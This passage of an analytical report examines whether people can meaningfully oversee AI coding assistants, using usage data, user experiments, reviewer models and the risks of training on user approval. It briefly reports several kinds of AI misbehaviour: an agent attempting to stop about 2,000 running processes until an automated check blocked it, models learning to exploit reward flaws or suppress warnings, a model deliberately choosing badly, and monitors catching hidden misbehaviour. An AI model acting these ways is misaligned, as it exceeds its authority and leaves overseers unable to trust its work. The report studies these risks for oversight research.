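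Some students kept or regained control. They had AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the result. They also relied on knowledge of the technologies involved, which some already had and others learned during the course. Students said a lecture and lab on working with AI helped, as did looser deadlines in the second half of the project.

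The study can't show how common either experience was. Its analysis was interpretive, all the students took the same course, and in choosing teams for the discussions, the researchers avoided those with serious conflicts or members who had not contributed. But the surveys' fixed-choice questions did not reveal the problem, which emerged only from the students' own words. Surveys of professionals could miss it too.

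### What the records of a coding agent show

Usage records don't depend on memory or on how people describe themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published several analyses of how people use it. By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could turn these requests off.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one prompt.)

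Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusual and may have worked differently from the start. People also interrupted for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

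People were also less involved in harder work. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps to approve and probably involve more choices of method.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Users are most likely to learn which method the agent intends to use from a plan, so the higher rejection rate is encouraging. But a user might reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the request or proposed to do too much, without considering the method.

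Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of most permission requests. The check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's project. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it would allow a route planner that ignores road lengths, because that code does none of these things.

### Who makes the decisions

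Anthropic has also tried to measure who makes the decisions in a coding session. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

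If the delivery firm asks for the shortest route, it has made a planning decision. The agent's choice of breadth-first search to find that route might count as planning, count as execution or not appear in the list at all. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that users choose most of the algorithms.

The same study measured expertise by having Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on the rules that a Python program must follow. After adjustment for the type and value of the work and other factors, novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

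Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is good news for people who know their subject but can't program, as long as verified success reflects what they need.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. A program that fails silently could produce all of these signs, so a session in which a novice accepts a wrong answer may count as a success. If so, the true gap between novices and experts would be wider than the reported one.

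The ratings of expertise could also exaggerate the gap, because they depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. When a session goes badly, even a knowledgeable user may look like a novice.

### Why an approval rate cannot measure judgment

Two people can accept the same share of an assistant's suggestions even if only one of them checks the code. Suppose 90% of the suggestions are right. An expert who accepts every right suggestion and rejects every wrong one will accept 90% overall. Someone who reads nothing and rejects one suggestion in ten at random will also accept 90% overall, including about 90% of the wrong ones.

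In general, the approval rate *A* is

*A* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Here *r* is the share of suggestions that are right, *a* is the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong ones that the user accepts. How well the user judges suggestions depends on the difference between *a* and *f*. A usage log records only *A*, the share of all suggestions that the user accepts, and many combinations of *r*, *a* and *f* produce the same *A*. Even if *r* were known, *a* and *f* would still be two unknowns in one equation.

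If nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. To find out how people respond to the harmful requests, researchers have to know which ones are harmful, as Wen and colleagues did in their experiment with students.

Anthropic commissioned a test of how carefully people check a coding assistant's permission requests. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used this result to argue for its automated check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that many testers approved requests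 out of habit.

Recognizing a dangerous command is also a different skill from recognizing an unsuitable algorithm. A user could read every request carefully and never approve a harmful one, but still not know whether the program uses a sensible method.

### Failures that people notice

Surveys also cover failures after release. Checksum (2026), which sells automated testing, surveyed 105 engineering leaders. In the previous 90 days, 61% had released generated code that caused an incident in a live system. About 74% had at some point withdrawn generated code because it failed in a way their unit tests had missed. Help Net Security reports that in the New Relic study, problems tended to appear in unusual cases or when a program did several things at once, often only after real users began using the software.

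A badly chosen algorithm, such as the one in the recursive Fibonacci program, could have caused some of these incidents. But the published figures don't separate bad algorithm choices from ordinary coding mistakes, misunderstood requirements or faulty connections between systems. They also don't show how often code written without AI would have caused incidents at the same companies.

Incident counts also overrepresent failures that are easy to see. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software, but the automated check blocked it. If the attempt had succeeded, somebody would have noticed quickly. A silent failure, such as the bakery plan that earned $100 too little, would probably never appear in the count.

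Mistakes in scientific code caused harm before coding assistants existed. O'Brien and colleagues cite journal papers in public policy and healthcare that were retracted in 2015 and 2016 because of coding errors.

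## Ways to help users judge a suggestion

Checking an assistant's work takes time, and some users spend so much time to catch so few errors that they would do better to skip it. On average, a check is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the program is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *C* is the cost of the check.

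Suppose an expert and a novice each receive a program with a 13% chance of being wrong, which is about how often the best model failed Hamdi and colleagues' simulation tasks when it couldn't run its code. Either user would lose 20 hours to an unnoticed error.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the check catches an error | 80% | 30% |
| Average saving | 0.13 × 0.8 × 20 = 2.1 hours | 0.13 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.8 hours |
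| Cost of the check | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Average result | 1.1 hours gained | 2.2 hours lost |

The novice is less able than the expert to judge the program and has less reason to try. A novice who followed advice to check more carefully would lose over two hours each time, unless an error could do more than 77 hours' worth of damage. If models improved until fewer than about 6% of programs were wrong, checking would no longer be worth the expert's time either.

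The calculation assumes that the user bears the loss. If a wrong program harms patients or customers, skipping the check may suit the user and still be a bad decision. The calculation also assumes that the effort and quality of the check are fixed, but a good remedy changes them. A certificate that takes two minutes to verify and exposes any wrong answer would be worth checking for both users.

### Explanations that people can check

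Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this view of overreliance with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

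On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route as an explanation made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced this overreliance on large mazes, where it saved the most work because those mazes took much longer to solve alone.

Four more experiments varied the effort involved or the pay for a correct answer. A route written as a list of directions was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people gave up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

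Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate, such as a path through a maze, which is slow to find but quick to check. Mazes are unusually easy to check because everyone can recognize a wall. Even then, the check may only be able to confirm that a way out exists, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

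Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments in which people worked with an AI. In all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit. People and AI together did better than either alone in three of those cases, but they also did so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the tasks differed in other ways. Many of the 24 involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, that no explanation could have let people verify on the spot.

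An explanation that people can't check may do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate. According to the summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. Fok and Weld also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust regardless of its quality.

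If the assistant tells the delivery firm, "I used breadth-first search because it is a standard, efficient way to find shortest routes," it is giving the harmful kind of explanation, one that sounds expert but that the firm can't test. "This method treats every stretch of road as equally long" is shorter and more useful, because the firm knows that its roads differ in length.

### Making people think before they accept

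A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think before they can continue, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Forcing functions reduced overreliance where explanations had not, although they didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective versions least, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the same interventions made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

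A programmer can attempt the code before looking at the AI's suggestion. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on JavaScript, participants worked on the problem before they saw the AI's solution. In pilot tests, many people had copied the AI's code without fully understanding the question. A user who has no idea which algorithm to use can't do this, but may still be able to predict something about the result, such as roughly how long a route should be if the program plans routes.

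The user could also question the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before deciding whether to use the draft, one group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

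Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two exercises by asking its users would probably choose the less effective one.

These were writing tasks, but the method could also suit algorithms, because a user can often judge an assumption without understanding the procedure that relies on it. Its weakness is that the list of assumptions may be incomplete. GPT-4o wrote the options in the experiment, and a coding assistant that overlooked the hills when it chose a route-finding method might also leave them off the list.

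Jarmak suggests interrupting programmers when they are accelerating, the mode in which Barke and colleagues saw people accept familiar-looking code within seconds. That could help a hurried expert. People who don't know which method they need are usually exploring, and they already check as well as they can. An interruption makes their check more work without improving it, unless it gives them a question they can answer. Jarmak recommends asking for specific evidence, since anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a click.

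### Explaining the code before using it

The most relevant trial with programmers tested a stricter kind of interruption. For *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) recruited 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular tool for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing courses.

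One group worked without AI, and two groups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Cursor editor. In one of the AI groups, participants had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before they could add it to the program. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another attempt. On average, participants needed 2.4 attempts. Most rejected explanations only repeated the request or the names in the code.

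Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and inserted a bug that made courses disappear when the user refreshed the page. Everyone had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time to build it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

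Having to explain the code cut the failure rate from 77% to 38% and added about 16 minutes. That is a large benefit for the extra time, but each group had only 26 people, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. At first, 72% of the people who had to write explanations found this annoying.

The study's design may have exaggerated the benefit. People had to answer a prompt about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the application stores), and the fault was in that part of the program. Answering the prompt may have taught them where to look for this fault without improving their understanding of the rest of the code. A test with several unrelated faults would show whether the benefit extends beyond this fault.

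The trial also measured repair, which is different from judging a method. To score 3, a person had to explain how the parts of the code worked together. Only scores of 4 and 5 required any mention of limitations or unusual cases. A user could therefore pass after explaining how breadth-first search explores a map, without realizing that it ignores road lengths. Asking users when the code would give a wrong answer might work better for choices of algorithm.

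### Highlighting doubtful code

Users could check a program faster if the assistant marked the parts most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs from Codex, an OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the words and symbols to which the model had given a low probability, and one had highlights on the parts that a programmer was most likely to change.

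| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit. A model may give a variable's name a low probability only because many other names would work, and it may give a mistake a high probability. Highlighting code that people were likely to edit made them faster than highlighting low-probability code did, but the differences in how many tests their code passed could be due to chance.

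The useful highlights also depended on corrections that an ordinary assistant can't rely on having. They showed what nine other programmers had changed when correcting the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could learn to predict edits from records of how programmers change generated code.

Neither kind of highlight is likely to expose a bad choice of algorithm. If an assistant uses breadth-first search to find the shortest route on a map with roads of different lengths, every line may correctly implement breadth-first search, leaving no wrong line to highlight. Highlights based on probabilities could even mislead users about which algorithm to choose, because a common algorithm would look more certain than a rare one that suits the problem better.

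### Showing the alternatives

Vasconcelos and colleagues cite qualitative research by Sun and colleagues that found programmers needed alternatives to uncertain suggestions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, showed 12 developers designs for quality indicators, usage statistics and controls for telling the assistant what they wanted. Their reactions were promising, but neither study measured whether such features led to better choices of algorithm.

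Alternatives would probably help most if each came with its conditions and its cost. For the delivery firm, an assistant might offer this:

| Method | When it finds the shortest route | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | All stretches are equally long | Fastest |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | Lengths differ, but none is negative | Nearly as fast |
| Bellman–Ford algorithm | Some lengths are negative, but no round trip has a negative total | Much slower on large maps |

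A firm that wanted to minimize the energy its electric vans use could pick the third method without understanding any of the algorithms. It knows that its vans recover charge downhill, and that no round trip leaves a van with more charge than it started with.

A list without conditions could make matters worse. Some of the programmers Barke and colleagues watched took repetition among Copilot's suggestions as a sign that the code was right. The firm would also have to trust the assistant to state the conditions correctly.

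### A second AI as reviewer

Many developers already ask a second AI to check the first one's work. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and then studied Reddit discussions. In those discussions, they found developers delegating parts of their supervision to other agents.

A reviewing model can help people by directing their attention. Jarmak describes a study by Kale and colleagues in which models monitored agents for hidden misbehaviour. With false alarms held at 1%, sending people only the suspicious cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything. The gain may not carry over to an agent that picks the wrong algorithm without hiding anything. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, somebody also has to deal with 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

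Fok and Weld's argument suggests that a reviewer's criticism is most useful when the user can verify it. If the reviewer says only "This algorithm may be unsuitable," a novice is left with two conflicting opinions. The novice could settle the matter by adding two distances if the reviewer instead said, "On this map of three towns, the program returns a 10-mile route, but the way through the village is 7 miles."

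Approval is harder to interpret because the reviewer may share the misreading that made a program wrong. Suppose 13% of programs are wrong, and the reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 3% of the programs it approves will be wrong. Now suppose half of the wrong programs contain a misreading that the reviewer shares, so it approves all of those and 20% of the other wrong ones. The share of approved programs that are wrong rises to about 9%. Requiring approval from more reviewers with the same misreading could not bring that share below about 7%.

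Two reviewers can also agree often because both approve nearly everything. In Jarmak's example, two reviewers agree on 90 out of 100 cases. Each approves 90% of the cases, so they would agree on about 82 even if they picked which ones to approve at random.

A different model is a better reviewer than a second copy of the first, as long as it is competent. Sankaranarayanan used GPT-4o to judge explanations of Claude's code partly because models tend to favour their own style of output. Different models can still share errors. In the trial by Hamdi and colleagues, a tester model from another company approved all 16 wrong programs among the coders' final submissions.

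### Published guidance

Bridgeford and colleagues based their ten rules for scientists on their own experience and did not test them. Other studies are relevant to six of the rules, but few tested exactly what the rule recommends.

| Rule | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think through a possible solution first | Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions, outside programming | People accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones |
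| Manage context, for example with files of project information | 288 agent runs by Khatri, summarized by Jarmak | Any effect on correctness was no larger than about 10 to 15 points |
| Write tests before code | Hamdi and colleagues' separate tester | The highest success rates in the study, but no direct comparison with the same models working alone |
| Use AI to plan and improve tests | Hamdi and colleagues' analysis of failed runs | In 73% of them, the agent's own tests left out conditions that mattered |
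| Monitor progress and restart when a conversation goes wrong | Laban and colleagues' study of long conversations, cited by Jarmak | Models lost track; Jarmak rates this as strong evidence for restarting |
| Review the code critically | Sankaranarayanan's required explanations | More people could repair the program later |

The other four rules are to gather knowledge of the field, separate framing the problem from coding, choose a suitable kind of tool, and make improvements in small steps. Observational studies, including the one by Barke and colleagues, give some support to the first three.

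Several of the rules depend on the user already being able to program. Bridgeford and colleagues advise users to become fluent in at least one programming language before relying on AI, and to compare the code they review with the solution they expected. Someone who has never chosen an algorithm has no expected solution. The first rule is probably the most useful for that person. It recommends using the AI to research common approaches before any coding starts, and asking it for specific references. A user who can't evaluate the method can still check whether a reference exists and show it to someone who understands it.

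## Does this weaken human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what a system does and can correct or stop it. A developer who reviews a program before it goes into service is doing this on a small scale. But many users approve methods that they could neither have chosen nor checked, which suggests the following argument:

1. People can oversee an AI's work only if they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.
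2. When the suggestion is a choice of method, many users cannot.
3. Using assistants slows the growth of the skill they would need.
4. Other checks do not close the gap.

If all four premises are true, human approval becomes a formality.

### Who makes the argument

Shen and Tamkin ran their experiment on learning a new library because they were concerned about supervision. They argue that human review of AI-written code adds safety only if engineers can understand the code and find errors. They also expect more capable systems to become harder to supervise if people get worse at understanding code. Their quiz therefore included debugging questions, which tested whether people could work out why code fails, and conceptual questions, which covered what someone needs to know to judge whether an assistant has used a library appropriately. The conceptual questions came closest to testing whether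 people could judge a choice of method.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in industrial control rooms. A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check that the computer is working properly. The operator can't follow the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task" when the decisions were automated because human judgment wasn't good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting them.

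Bainbridge also thought the necessary skill would fade. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run plants by hand, but Bainbridge did not expect later generations to have the same skills. Automatic alarms could help, but somebody would have to notice when an alarm stopped working.

Her operators sometimes had only seconds to act. A delivery firm can test a route planner for a week before relying on it, but the extra time helps only if the firm knows what to test.

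Approval can become a formality even for people who can judge the AI's choices. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference. The paper draws the idea of "fly-by approval" from this discussion. An agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners on websites. More training in algorithms would not stop people from doing this.

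### Compilers and sorting libraries

People already depend on software they can't evaluate. Almost every programmer uses a compiler to translate code into processor instructions, but few could say whether it does so correctly. Most have never read the sorting routine they call. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* points out that developers have long used libraries they did not fully understand, and that no single person has to understand a whole system. One participant in a discussion held by van Heesch and colleagues saw no loss of responsibility in not knowing how a component worked inside, as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside.

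The first premise is therefore too strong. People can oversee a system without judging every part of it, as long as they have good reason to trust the parts they can't judge.

Users who cannot evaluate an algorithm have some reason to trust one from a popular library, because the library is public, it stays the same until its developers release a new version, and many people test it by using it. Suppose a routine fails once in 100,000 uses. If programs around the world call it a million times a day, it fails about ten times a day, and somebody will probably report the fault. A delivery firm that runs its own AI-generated routine 20 times a day would meet the same fault about once in 14 years. Assistants also make a new choice for each request, so another firm that asks for a route planner may get a different one, and its experience may be of little help in judging the first firm's program.

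Compilers and sorting routines also make a safer kind of choice. A compiler may rearrange a calculation to make it faster, but it should not change the result. A sorting library may switch between algorithms, but the list comes out in order either way. Choosing between breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, however, can change the route. Even if a library implements both perfectly, the caller still has to pick the one that suits the roads. The comparison with libraries therefore supports trusting an assistant's code to carry out a method correctly, but gives much less support for trusting its choice of method.

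### Could generated code earn the same trust?

The firm can easily remove some of the difference. It can save a generated program and keep using it, so that the program builds up a track record. It can also ask the assistant to call an established library wherever one exists, which leaves less new code to test.

Tests and written records could help with the choice of method. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* recommends tests that express what a system is for, and decision records that state what a team chose, why, and what it rejected. For the route planner, a record might state that the method assumes no negative lengths, and a test might reject any map that contains one. If the firm later bought electric vans and its maps then included negative lengths, the program would stop with an error instead of returning a bad route, even if the person who commissioned it had left.

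If the assistant that overlooked the hills also writes the decision record, the record will probably leave them out too, because a record is limited by what its author understands. Participants in the discussion reported that they already had AI write their decision records, but one company let only people edit the short document that set the rules for both its developers and its agents.

Users could also share the choice of algorithm. Participants used the word "harness" for everything around a language model that supplies context, sets rules and checks output. A company could build a harness that sends every routing request to one well-tested solver, so that all its users relied on the same solver and any of them could expose a fault. This would give generated programs nearly the same standing as a library, at least for common problems. One participant remarked that whoever builds the harness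 has in effect designed the software. But another said nobody knew how to check the quality of a harness except by looking at its output. Van Heesch and colleagues add that good output is weak evidence of a good harness, because the task may have been easy or the model may have been good enough to manage without the harness.

### When the model chooses better than an expert

Users may not need to judge the method if the model is better at choosing it than they are, or even better than a specialist. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence for this from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as selecting data to train a language model on. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to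 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared every model with the best human attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one problem, so its average covers seven. An attempt cost about $282 with Opus 5.5 and about $9,123 with an expert.

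The users in this report are usually much less skilled than those experts, so a model this good would nearly always choose better than they could. But the conditions suited the models, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately used problems with quick, reliable scoring, where a poor choice soon led to a poor score. When they hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the best expert's. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to use the score. But someone who asks for a statistical analysis has no score to consult either.

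A good average also hides bad choices. The results for individual problems often differed by a factor of ten or more, and Jaffe and Sherburn averaged them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A model that was four times as efficient as the best expert on six problems and a twelfth as efficient on the seventh would still average 2.3 times the expert's efficiency. A user with the seventh problem would see an explanation as fluent as the others and could not tell from the average that the model had chosen badly.

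### When to defer anyway

Deferring to the assistant can still be the best policy. Suppose it picks a sound method for 90 problems out of 100. A user who tries to catch its mistakes rejects five of the ten unsound methods, but also 18 of the 90 sound ones, and only half of her replacements are sound. She corrects two or three unsound choices but replaces nine sound methods with unsound ones. This leaves her with about 84 sound methods, fewer than if she had accepted everything. When only half of her replacements are sound, her interventions help only if more than half of the methods she rejects are unsound.

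Her judgment is more useful if she can refer the 23 suspicious cases to an expert. If the expert always chooses well, she ends up with 95 sound methods, compared with about 92 if she sent 23 cases at random.

Deferring to the assistant makes sense if it has a better record on that kind of problem than any affordable alternative and a bad choice would do limited damage. Similarly, participants in the architects' discussion would accept a proposal they didn't fully understand if they could estimate how much harm it might do, but wanted more checking where uncertainty was high or a decision would be hard to reverse. A baker can estimate the harm, because a poor plan loses at most a day's takings, but this is harder for a scientist whose drug study will influence treatment.

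A user who sensibly defers to the assistant still approves all ten of the unsound methods, so her employer learns nothing from her approval that it couldn't learn from the assistant's record. She may benefit from the assistant while providing no oversight. That becomes dangerous if the record stops applying, because she would keep approving the assistant's suggestions. The record might not apply if her problem is unusual, the company has changed the model, or the model has started to choose badly on purpose.

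### How much the other checks leave open

The fourth premise is false where a program can supply a certificate, but most other checks are weaker.

Participants in the architects' discussion agreed that the usual tests and automatic code checks should remain the main safeguard, since people made mistakes too. But these tools mostly check whether code does what its author intended. An AI reviewer can also question the method, although it may share the misreading that led to the mistake. The models in *TasteVal* were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run to measure this variation. A model can therefore be good at proposing experiments and still accept their results too readily.

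The gap is widest when no certificate exists, a wrong answer looks like a right one, and the user doesn't know which assumption to question, as in the regression with nearly indistinguishable drug effects. The argument that this reliance weakens oversight is strong in such cases, but they are a small part of what people ask assistants to do.

### Does delegation feed on itself?

The third premise would matter more if losing skill made people delegate more. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) propose such a cycle, in which students who trust AI use it routinely and lose the habit of thinking problems through. They then find it harder to work alone, so they rely on AI more.

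The evidence is a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. For students one standard deviation above average in AI use, the researchers' model predicted scores 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the desire to understand. Students who were confident with computers and comfortable with risk were more prone to this pattern, and experience with AI did not protect them.

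The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show what caused what. Students who already dislike thinking about coursework may use AI more. The students also reported their own habits, and Choudhuri and colleagues did not test what the students could do. The idea that weaker habits lead in turn to heavier AI use, which would make this a cycle, remains a hypothesis.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a similar loop occurs among software developers. The paper reviews 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners. One practitioner described accepting features without review and then getting lost in their own projects. According to the paper, researchers have yet to investigate the loop.

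Even if the cycle is real, it might level off. Suppose each extra unit of delegation reduces skill by half a unit, and each lost unit of skill leads to half a unit more delegation. One extra unit of delegation then leads to another quarter, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of about 1.33 units. Delegation would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Nobody has measured either effect for programmers.

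The direct evidence for the third premise comes from experiments such as Shen and Tamkin's, in which people who used an assistant learned less about a software library in an hour. That matters for a student or junior developer who would otherwise have learned to choose methods, but it matters little for a baker who was never going to study linear programming. However, the baker may one day need an expert to review a plan, and experts start out as juniors. One participant in the architects' discussion said juniors now ask AI the questions they would once have asked a senior colleague.

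Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would otherwise get so little practice. A software team could similarly choose the algorithm for an occasional task before asking the assistant.

### Approval as a training signal

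Companies also use people's approval to train models. Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, trains its editor's code-suggestion model using data on which suggestions users accept and reject. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor also trains its agent's model on interactions with real users.

Training on user approval can improve the choice of method only if users approve sound methods more often than unsound ones. If an expert approves 90% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones, the model receives much more reward for choosing well. If a novice approves 85% of both, the model receives the same reward either way, and anything else that affects approval will shape it. If users were less likely to accept a program that came with a warning, such as "This method treats every stretch of road as equally long," training would discourage the warning that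 could have helped the delivery firm. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students approved more wrong programs after the model was trained with rewards for passing easy tests, although critics dispute how much of that result came from faults in the training.

Cursor acknowledges that a model can learn to exploit flaws in how a company turns users' behaviour into rewards. But it argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to cheat works as a bug report. This is a good answer only for failures that users notice, since they don't complain about silent ones.

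A complaint also has to be traced to the decision that caused it. An agent may make hundreds of choices before a user reacts to the result, and Cursor notes that a single reward for a long run does little to show which choice was wrong. The company now gives its model written feedback on particular steps. That could work for algorithm choices too, but a person or another program would first have to recognize that the algorithm was the problem.

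### Answering for a choice nobody can explain

Someone is still responsible for the program. Participants in the architects' discussion agreed that a person must always be accountable, and one said "the AI did it" should never be an excuse. A participant with a legal background wanted there to be one human who could be punished.

People who are liable for a program's errors have more reason to be careful, but liability doesn't make them able to check the program. If they have almost no chance of catching an error, checking may not be worth the effort. They can still refuse to use the program, pay someone else to check it, or take the risk.

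In a team, it may be enough for one member to understand the choice. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, says a team has cognitive debt when nobody can confidently explain how its system works or predict the effect of a change. Storey saw this happen to a student team building a product with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

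Practitioners describe similar trouble at work. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. These are individual accounts, and the review does not estimate how common they are. The number of sources peaked the month after a widely read post by Storey, so some writers may have been responding to the same idea.

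Storey's proposed remedy is a tool for making guided tours of a program that link users' needs to design decisions, code, tests and open questions. People have to select and explain the stops themselves, because Storey thinks this effort builds understanding. The tool is a prototype, and a demonstration can't show whether it works. But a tour of the route planner would at least need a stop for the choice of algorithm, and a team that couldn't explain that choice would know it had a problem.

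The architects doubted that one person could be accountable for a very large system built by AI. In one participant's view, either the AI supplier pays for the damage or the owner employs enough people to oversee the system properly. A small delivery firm can't afford a team of programmers. Unless the supplier accepts liability, the firm's best option may be to pay an expert for an hour to review the one decision it can't explain.
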